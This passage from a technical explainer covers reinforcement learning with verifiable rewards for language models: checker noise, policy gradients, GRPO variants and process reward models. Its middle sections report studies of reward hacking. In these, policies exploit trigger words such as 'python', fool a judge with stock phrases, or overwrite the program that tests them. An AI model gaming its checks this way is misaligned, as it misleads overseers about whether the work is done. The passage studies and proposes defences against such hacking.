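A $J$ between 0 and 1 weakens the training signal, but right answers still earn more on average than wrong ones. At zero, both earn the same on average, so the model can't learn from the reward which answers are right. Below zero, training makes wrong answers more likely. The rule-based checker in Cai's comparison has a $J$ of 0.90, and the language model has a $J$ of 0.50.

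In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyzed how this affects a whole training run with GRPO, which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards. The gap between right and wrong answers then becomes $J/\sigma$. In their model, a policy with any positive $J$ eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect checker, and noise affects only how long this takes. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python with artificial errors in the reward, accuracy rose for $J$ above 0 and fell for $J$ below 0, as predicted.

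Real training runs end before they reach this long-run result, though. Gupta and Joshi report that at $J = 0.3$, the model in that experiment scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. The formula suggests one reason the score was lower with false positives. If a policy is right 15% of the time, false positives add far more variance than false negatives because there are more wrong answers to misjudge. At $J = 0.3$, the gap is about 1.4 standard deviations with false negatives alone and about 0.7 with false positives alone.

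Plesner and colleagues also found that training can tolerate many checker errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with GRPO, which compares attempts in groups, and inverted all the test results in randomly chosen groups. With 20% of groups inverted, the score stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached without errors, and with 30% it was two points lower. At 40% and above, it dropped substantially. They caution that the uncertainty is larger than these small differences. At 20%, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

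Errors did more harm when they affected single attempts than when they affected whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, inverting the rewards of single attempts lowered Qwen3 8B's best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, while inverting whole groups lowered it to 89.1%. Inverting single attempts distorts the comparison between attempts in the same group, whereas inverting a whole group reverses every advantage in it, which the other groups can outweigh.

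Some results don't fit the formula. Lv and colleagues, cited in the survey, found that a Qwen model still learned well when rewards were inverted on 40% of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower progress. Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, for which $J$ is 0, and its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One suspected cause is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from their first 60%. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a gain on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a reward is good.

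### Errors that a policy can repeat

The derivation of $J$ assumes that the checker treats all wrong answers alike, but real checkers don't. For example, a checker that reads the first number in a response will accept a particular kind of wrong answer every time. This error is *systematic*, so a policy that happens to produce such an answer is rewarded each time it repeats it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can compute exactly, and introduced one kind of error at a time into the checker. The table shows the share of new problems that Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved on a single attempt after training, as judged by the correct checker. Before training, it solved 20.6%.

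| Error built into the checker | Solved after training (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 |

The "python" rule did the most damage even though it caused few errors at first, when the model rarely wrote the word. A checker's error rate depends on what the policy writes, which changes during training. As the policy learns to write the word, $f$ rises towards 1 and $J$ falls towards 0, so an error rate measured before training doesn't reveal the danger.

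The two trigger words had different effects because the model used them differently. With "Certainly", it opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. Once every rollout earned a reward, the reward gave no signal for further improvement. With "python", the model wrote code instead of doing the arithmetic and made up the output, since it couldn't run anything, and training then rewarded this habit.

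Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger, which is the average advantage, under the correct checker, of the rollouts that contain it. A negative value means these rollouts are worse than the policy's average. They tested about 60 three-word phrases as triggers on OLMo3-7B, with one training run for each, and four phrases showed the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Share of rollouts at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
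|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

When phrases associated with good solutions spread, accuracy stalled at a middling level. "Let me verify" was associated with bad solutions, but it was so rare that it disappeared before the policy could exploit it. "Reason step by" was common enough to become dominant, and the model eventually repeated its prompt instead of answering.

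The damage also depends on how reliably the error occurs. When the "python" rule applied only 80% of the time, training slowed down but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the model didn't exploit the rule and learned almost normally. A made-up answer with the trigger then earns 0.5 on average, while a correct answer earns 1. When the rule always applies, both earn 1. The starting model matters too, since the rule had no effect on an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote "python" during training.

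False negatives were much less harmful than false positives, because a policy gets no reward for triggering them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo padded its responses with repeated English words that made the detector misclassify them. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

Training can also collapse when nobody has deliberately corrupted the judge. When Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a judge that could be fooled by stock opening phrases, 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as just the words "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. Of the 58 studies they surveyed, 46 trained a policy, and 44 of those used a Qwen model, so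 their evidence comes largely from one model family.

### Does training inherit errors or amplify them?

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how worrying checker errors are. One view, which Rad and Plesner and their colleagues support, is that an imperfect checker mostly slows training, and that any wrong answers it rewards are ones the model was already producing. The other is that reinforcement learning leads the model to find the checker's weaknesses and exploit them more and more often.

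The best evidence that training can tolerate errors in a real test suite comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang registered the main analyses before collecting the data, then trained two groups of models on the same 250 programming tasks with the same settings. One group earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing a separate set of about 105 per task. Each group consisted of five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Zhang repeated the experiment on two other model families.

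The weak tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but the models trained on them did only 0.20 points worse on new tasks, with a 95% confidence bound of 0.75 points on the loss. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test set did not grow over the 400 steps. The untrained models were already writing the same kinds of wrong programs, so training seems to have preserved existing mistakes rather than taught the models new ways to pass the weak tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases for the Qwen model and judged about half to be real bugs, with flawed tests and similar problems accounting for most of the rest. Larger models and longer runs could behave differently.

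In other experiments, hacking grew during training. The survey reports that Khalifa and colleagues trained models in a setting where the model could overwrite the program that tested it. They first fine-tuned six models on another model's traces, only 1.2% of which contained this trick. Two of the six began using it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their performance on the real task collapsed. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a setting where the true reward could be computed exactly, and found that training against an overly lenient verifier reduced that reward in every replication run.

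*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) proposes an explanation for both sets of results. It starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, which leaves the proportions among accepted answers unchanged, as it did for A and C in the pens example. Under that policy, hacking would make up exactly the same share of accepted answers as before training. But an actual model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update on one problem also shifts its answers to others.

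They tested this on a tiny model with about 100,000 parameters and 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong one. Suppose it accepts 97 for 7 × 8 but for no other problem. Whenever the model answers 97 to one of the other 63 problems, it gets no reward, and the update makes 97 less likely for every problem, including 7 × 8. If the checker accepts 97 for all 64 problems, the model is always rewarded for answering 97, so this correction never happens.

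Before training, an average of 12.8% of rewarded answers per problem were wrong. This share fell to 2.5% when the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem. When it accepted the same wrong answer for every problem, the share ended at 16.0%, but the runs varied too much to establish an increase. With GRPO's sampling, the share clearly rose, by 66 percentage points. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the result no longer depended on how many problems shared the error.

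If this holds for large models, the two views describe different errors. Zhang's weak tests each let through wrong programs for one task, while overwriting the test program works on every task. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and it doesn't fit perfectly. Their model predicts that hacking should shrink when errors are specific to one task, but Zhang found that it stayed level. The direction of the effect in Li and colleagues' experiment also changed with the learning rate. Still, the idea fits the "python" result, where one habit earned a reward on every sum.

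Reward hacking may harm more than a model's accuracy on the task. Zhang cites a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that a model that learns to hack its rewards can become misaligned more broadly.

### Testing and repairing the checker

Developers can look for a checker's weaknesses before training. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) borrows *fuzzing*, the practice of testing software with many awkward inputs. A mathematics checker that accepted the first number in a response passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 28, and tightening the numerical tolerance cut it to 0. In 94 of 100 runs, a simple trial-and-error search over ready-made responses earned a reward for a wrong answer within two tries.

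However, a stricter checker may be able to read fewer responses. Ray ran the same kind of test on math-verify, an open-source checker, which accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. A stricter alternative accepted none of them but could read only 76 of the 100 test responses, compared with 90 for math-verify. Ray used simple stand-ins for a policy and trained no language model, so the study shows that such bugs can be found but doesn't measure how much fixing them improves training.

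For an audit, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model before training and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the larger set. These counts predicted on which tasks wrong programs would later earn reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the reward given to wrong programs. In that experiment, though, better tests made the training score more accurate without making the model much more capable.

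Li and colleagues suggest choosing which checker errors to fix by how widely the model repeats a mistake. They compared two patches that removed the same number of errors from a checker. One blocked a wrong answer that had passed on every problem, and the other blocked wrong answers that had each passed on only one. The first patch left the model 8 points more accurate at one learning rate and 38 points more accurate at a higher one.

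A second check can reduce false negatives. TinyV, one of the methods in Gupta and Joshi's survey, uses a small language model to review only the answers that the rules reject. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made each training step take 6% longer, though its developers didn't report how many wrong answers it accepted. A more accurate checker doesn't always produce a much better policy. xVerify was far better than math-verify at classifying answers, but using it as the reward added only 0.8 points.

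Exploitable errors are harder to protect against. When Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with the correct one, using the correct one at every tenth step was mostly enough to get past a plateau like the one with "Certainly", but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. In another experiment in the survey, Li, Wu and Liu fine-tuned a judge to reject the meaningless responses that had fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search still found inputs that fooled the repaired judges 9% to 31% of the time.

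Training can also include a second reward for doing what the user wanted. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier systems that used a preference model or a language-model judge to provide this reward, and notes that they need extra memory and computation throughout training. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested any defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a handful of models.

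## How a reward changes the model: policy gradients and GRPO

*Policy gradient* methods use the scores a checker gives to rollouts to adjust the model's parameters and raise the average reward. This works because a small adjustment to the parameters changes how often the policy writes each solution. The training program can't work backwards through the checker, because a reward of 0 or 1 doesn't show which small adjustment would have raised it.

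### From scores to updates

For one prompt $x$, the expected reward $J$ is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its reward $R(x,y)$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ is the direction in which to move the parameters so that $J$ rises fastest. Since the reward for a given answer doesn't depend on the parameters,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

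The second step uses the rule that the gradient of $\log \pi$ is the gradient of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$. This turns the sum into an average over the policy's answers, which we can estimate by sampling.

1. Sample several rollouts from the policy.
2. For each rollout, compute the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction that makes this rollout more likely.
3. Multiply that gradient by the rollout's reward.
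4. Average the results and move the parameters a small step in that direction.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the third step drops the failures and keeps the successes at full weight. SFT follows the same log-probability gradient, so the update is equivalent to SFT on the policy's own correct samples. This is why STaR's filter approximates a policy gradient. The match is exact only while the model being trained is still the one that generated the samples, but STaR takes many steps on each batch.

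Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, tested whether training samples need to come from the current policy. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct solutions from either the starting model or the current policy. The two versions did about equally well at first, but samples from the current policy gave clearly better results later, when the policy had moved further from the starting model.

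Most methods also subtract a *baseline* $b$, such as the policy's average reward, and weight each rollout by its advantage $R - b$. For the pens problem, the advantages are the previous section's +0.65 for a right answer and −0.35 for a wrong one. The update then directly lowers the probability of a sampled failure, which would have no effect without a baseline.

On average, the baseline leaves the direction of the update unchanged. It contributes $b$ times the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which is zero because probabilities always add up to 1:

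$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The baseline reduces noise. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score for each of the four solutions. The average push on A's score is +0.195 per rollout with or without the baseline, but the baseline cuts the variance between rollouts from 0.113 to 0.033, so the program needs less than a third as many samples for an equally precise estimate.

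### PPO's value model and clipping

An average reward shows how good a whole rollout was, but not which tokens made it good. PPO estimates each token's contribution with a value model, which predicts the final reward from the text so far. A token's advantage is roughly the change in that prediction when the token appears. For the pens problem, a perfect value model would give these numbers.

| Text so far | Expected reward | Change due to the latest number |
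|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.35 | |
| 4 (start of A or B) | 0.43 | +0.08 |
| 4 × 6 = 24 | 1.00 | +0.57 |
| 4 × 6 = 28 | 0.00 | −0.43 |
| 9 (start of C) | 1.00 | +0.65 |
| 6 (start of D) | 0.00 | −0.35 |

The value model would locate B's mistake at the 28. It would also give its largest bonus to the 9 that begins C, because C always ends in 15. PPO usually uses generalized advantage estimation, which combines the value model's predictions with the reward that followed.

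Shao and colleagues point out that it is hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token, because the reward usually comes only at the last one. The value model is also typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation.

PPO's other main feature deals with stale samples. For efficiency, a training program generates many rollouts at once, splits them into smaller batches and updates the policy on each batch in turn. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the remaining rollouts. PPO therefore computes, for each token, the ratio

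$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the rollout. It then maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops affecting the update once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. If a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the update can still correct it.

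### GRPO's group average

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO to avoid the value model. For each question, the policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in rollout $i$ receives the same advantage $\hat{A}_i$. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping, averages over the tokens of each rollout and then over the group, and subtracts a KL penalty. Three groups of four attempts at the pens problem show how the advantage works.

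| Group | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, −1, +1, −1 |
| A, B, B, D | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| B, B, D, D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first group, the update reinforces the invalid solution C exactly as much as A. It also discourages B's correct subtraction as strongly as its wrong multiplication. In the second group, the single success is reinforced more strongly because it is rare. The third group provides no learning signal, and neither would a group in which every answer was right. Groups with no successes are common for hard problems. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, all the attempts will fail in 85% of groups of 16.

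Extra rewards can turn these empty groups into misleading ones. With the format reward of 0.1 from the previous section, a group of four wrong answers, only one of them in a box, gets rewards of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the small weight, so the boxed wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone correct answer in a group of four. *EFRame* (2025) describes this problem for length rewards, which can favour a wrong answer for being short or penalise a right one for being long. It therefore uses two-valued rewards whenever possible.

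In the original experiments, GRPO with 64 rollouts per question raised a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also outperformed SFT on fresh correct samples on a smaller model, which Shao and colleagues credit to GRPO's graded rewards and its penalties for failures. However, GRPO took its rewards from a learned reward model, while SFT used an answer check to filter its samples, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of penalising failures.

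### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known run with rule-based outcome rewards produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the predecessor of R1. The DeepSeek team applied GRPO to the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base without first doing SFT on reasoning traces, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They prompted the model only to write a reasoning process inside one pair of tags and an answer inside another. The reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward.

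Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 steps. The KL penalty was light, with a coefficient of 0.001 compared with 0.04 in DeepSeekMath. The team also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed changes to the policy without keeping it close to the original model.

Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a single attempt. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model checked earlier steps or tried other approaches in more of them. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in these passages.

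The longer responses depended on the researchers' settings as well as the model's own adaptation, although *DeepSeek-R1* attributes them solely to the adaptation. At step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both response length and accuracy jumped. A later section discusses whether the run gave the model new abilities or made existing ones more reliable.

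R1-Zero's reward covered only correctness and layout, and the model was weak in areas the reward did not cover. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one response, and it was limited at writing and open-ended questions. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the work, compares R1-Zero with the finished R1, which went through several more training stages. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, R1-Zero scored 46.6% and R1 scored 83.3%. R1-Zero did better on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, scoring 75.8% compared with 71.5% for R1.

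The R1 team used no neural reward model on reasoning tasks, for either final answers or single steps, because they had found such models prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model to keep up with the policy would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the pipeline. DeepSeekMath had updated its reward model on new samples as the policy changed. R1's later training used preference reward models for general tasks, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

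### Length and difficulty

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the growth in R1-Zero's responses, which many people took as a sign of deeper reasoning, to the way GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length. Suppose two wrong rollouts both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens while the other has 1,000. Each token gets a push of −0.01 in the short rollout and −0.001 in the long one. The policy can therefore reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by writing more. Among right answers, the division favors short ones, because each of their tokens gets a stronger positive push.

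Their correction, called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides by a fixed constant instead of the rollout's length and drops the division by the standard deviation. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, responses under ordinary GRPO kept getting longer even when the reward was barely improving. Dr. GRPO largely stopped this, made wrong answers much shorter and kept accuracy about the same. All five open-source versions of PPO that the researchers examined also divided by response length, although PPO's objective as they state it does not.

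It is unclear how much of R1-Zero's growth this explains. *DeepSeek-R1* writes the objective for whole responses, without dividing by length, though the formula may be shorthand. Liu and colleagues also found passages of self-correction in DeepSeek-V3-Base before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero produced more of them, but responses with them were not necessarily more accurate.

*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that the length bias should favour shorter responses when a model trains only on successes and longer ones when it trains only on failures. The researchers repeated their comparison of the two with the corrected method and found the same accuracy trends, so the length bias did not account for them.

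Dividing by the standard deviation causes what Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias. If the policy solves a question half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages double. If it solves a question once in 16 attempts, the standard deviation is 0.24, so they roughly quadruple. Very easy questions get the same boost as very hard ones. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, dividing by such small numbers can also make the updates unstable. The overview also shows that without the division, the advantage equals that of REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), up to a constant factor. RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group.

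Even with this bias, half-solved questions still get the largest updates, because both outcomes are common. The absolute values of the advantages for a question with one success in 16 add up to 23% of the total for a half-solved question without the division, and 48% with it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares what each method maximises. If $p$ is the policy's success rate on a question, then with large groups GRPO raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, while Dr. GRPO raises the average of $p$ itself. Both reach their maximum when the policy solves every question. The choice affects which questions the policy learns first, and a developer may sometimes want the extra weight on the hardest ones.

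### Clipping and wasted groups

Other teams had trouble reproducing DeepSeek's results. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that plain GRPO brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to only 30% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's run on the same base model had reached 47%. The DAPO team closed the gap with five changes, added one after another.

| Setup | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
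| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore rollouts cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + penalise responses gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
| + give every token in the group equal weight | 42 |
| + replace groups that are all right or all wrong | 50 |

The DAPO team raised the upper clipping limit because the policy's attempts at a question became nearly identical during training, which left little to compare. They traced this loss of variety to the old limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token's probability can rise from 0.9 to 1, but from 0.01 it can rise only to 0.012 before the token stops affecting the update. They set the upper limit to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8. A probability of 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128, and this small difference compounds. If a token reached its limit with every new batch of rollouts, its probability would take 22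 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one. DeepSeek used a far looser setting, $\varepsilon = 10$, in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning and warned that lower values can cut off the gradient for many tokens.

The largest gain came with the last change, dynamic sampling. As the policy improves, there are more questions it gets right on every attempt, so fewer groups in each batch affect the update. DAPO keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with groups that contain both right and wrong answers. This requires more rollouts per update, but in the team's test the policy reached the same accuracy sooner.

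DAPO's two changes for long responses are needed because a rollout that hits the length limit has no final answer, so it normally counts as a failure even if its reasoning was sound. DAPO first left such rollouts out of the update, then added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily until the limit of 20,480. Weighting every token equally serves much the same purpose as Dr. GRPO's fixed divisor. Equal weighting added only one point, though the team says it made training more stable.

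It is hard to say precisely how much each change contributed to these gains. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the effect of each change may depend on the ones before it. The full recipe reached 50% with half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run. Like Liu and colleagues, the DAPO team dropped the KL penalty, because they expected a reasoning model to move far from its starting point.

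### One ratio for the whole response

In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team describe a different problem with the ratio $\rho_t$. Reweighting old samples works when the results are averaged over many samples, but GRPO computes each token's ratio from a single sampled token. They argue that this adds noise that builds up over long responses and can make training collapse irreversibly.

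The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. After a single update to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same text changed, so the token ratios swung widely. GRPO trained this model properly only when the model was forced to reuse the earlier choice of experts, which takes extra memory and communication.

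Their method, GSPO, keeps the group-based advantage but replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole response $y$, adjusted for its length $|y|$:

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}.$$

Suppose every token in a 1,000-token response becomes 0.1% more likely. The whole response is then 2.7 times as likely, but $s$ is only 1.001. Because averaging keeps $s$ close to 1, the clipping range has to be very narrow. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 to 1.0004, so this response would add nothing to the gradient if its advantage were positive. GRPO's usual limits would not clip any of its tokens.

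In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet it learned more from the same amount of computation and didn't need to reuse the earlier choice of experts. They take this as evidence that GRPO's token-level signal is mostly noise. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) challenges part of that explanation. It compares two runs that trained the same kind of Qwen3 model with GSPO's clipping, one with the reweighting that corrects for stale samples and one without. The learning curves mostly overlapped, so the reweighting may not matter much. This suggests that GSPO works because it excludes responses that have drifted too far.

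In 2025, the Qwen team reported using GSPO for its latest Qwen3 models. *ACLArena* (2026) also uses GSPO, at every stage of training agents on a sequence of tasks, and *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) uses it to keep mixture-of-experts training stable. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) instead uses DAPO so that rare successes, such as a bug fix that passes every test, can have a larger effect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses keep getting longer but not more accurate. These choices show that no single variant has replaced the others in research, but they are weak evidence about what the developers of the largest open models use.

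GSPO is stable, but *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that its single ratio obscures differences between tokens and that its narrow clipping range can limit useful updates. Zheng and colleagues define a version of GSPO that accepts a separate advantage for each token, but an outcome reward supplies only one advantage per rollout.

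## Process reward models: how single steps are scored

An outcome reward gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step separately, but PRMs differ in what their scores measure.

### Correct steps and promising steps

A score can estimate whether a step is correct or how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from that point. The two estimates usually agree, because a wrong step tends to lead to a wrong answer. They differ for solution C, whose only calculation is 9 + 6 = 15. If a model continues from that step eight times and reaches the right answer, 15, every time, the estimated chance of success is 1, even though the step is invalid.

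The chance of success also depends on which model finishes the solution. A weak model may never solve a hard problem from a correct first step, even if a stronger model usually would from the same step.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) scores a step by how much it changes the chance of success. This score is close to the advantage that PPO estimates with its value model. The table applies these measures to the example policy, which solves the pens problem 35% of the time.

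| Step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4 × 6 = 24 | Yes | 1 | +0.65 |
| A: 24 − 9 = 15 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| B: 4 × 6 = 28 | No | 0 | −0.35 |
| B: 28 − 9 = 19 | Debatable | 0 | 0 |
| C: 9 + 6 = 15 | No | 1 | +0.65 |
| D: 6 + 4 = 10 | No | 0 | −0.35 |

A's subtraction earns nothing under the last measure, since this policy never gets it wrong.

### Labels from people

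In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 base model to write solutions with one step per line, then had people judge whether the steps were correct, labelling them positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is valid but doesn't bring the solution any closer. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from the MATH benchmark.

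Labellers stopped at the first wrong step. This kept the work manageable and made the comparison with outcome labels simpler, because the only extra information in the step labels was where a wrong solution first went wrong. It also spared the labellers from judging steps like B's subtraction. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the usual training objective for such data. If the PRM gives step $t$ a probability $c_t$ of being correct, and the first mistake is at step $j$, training maximises

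$$\log(1 - c_j) + \sum_{t<j} \log c_t.$$

Suppose a PRM gives the first three steps of a solution probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being correct, and the labeller found the first mistake in the third. The PRM then gives the labeller's verdict a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.504, and training raises this probability. Any steps after the third have no effect.

To get the most from the labellers' time, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed them solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these. Because of this selection, only 14% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer, although 73% of the labelled steps were correct. They retrained the PRM with the new labels between rounds of labelling.

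They tested the PRM by *best-of-N selection*, in which a model writes $N$ solutions to a problem, the PRM picks the one with the highest score, and a program checks its answer. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM's choice was right for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, the set now known as MATH-500. An outcome reward model (ORM) did only slightly better than majority voting, which picks the most common answer, and the PRM's lead over both grew with $N$. They also used questions from science exams and mathematics competitions published after they had assembled the pretraining data. With 100 solutions per question, the PRM's choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

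Those results don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the ORM had trained on different and far more numerous solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. They trained reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

- the large PRM's verdict on each step, up to the first mistake
- the large PRM's verdict on the whole solution
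- a check of the final answer

Step labels worked best at every amount of data. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM also beat the answer check, which the researchers attribute to solutions like C that the answer check wrongly accepts. In the same setting, they estimated from the slopes of fitted lines that favouring convincing wrong solutions was 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. Retraining the model that chose the solutions brought no further gain.

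Lightman and colleagues measured how well a PRM selects among finished answers. They deliberately did not train the generator with reinforcement learning, so their results don't establish that step scores make good training rewards. The PRM also missed some errors. In one probability problem, it did not flag a solution that counted 5 ways for two people to swap balls of the same colour when there were 10.

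### From step scores to a solution score

Best-of-N selection needs one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities, which gives the probability that every step is correct. The main alternative is to take the lowest step score, and the two methods can select different solutions.

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Ten steps at 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
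| Short | 0.97, 0.97, 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The product scores the short solution higher even though it contains the most doubtful step. Lightman and colleagues noted this slight bias against long solutions, but it hardly affected their results. The product reached 78.2% and the minimum 77.6% when they counted neutral steps as correct, and 77.4% and 77.8% when they didn't.

Multiplying the step scores makes less sense if they are chances of success. If each of four steps scores 0.5, the solution still has a 0.5 chance of success after the fourth, but the product is 0.06.

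### Labels from rollouts

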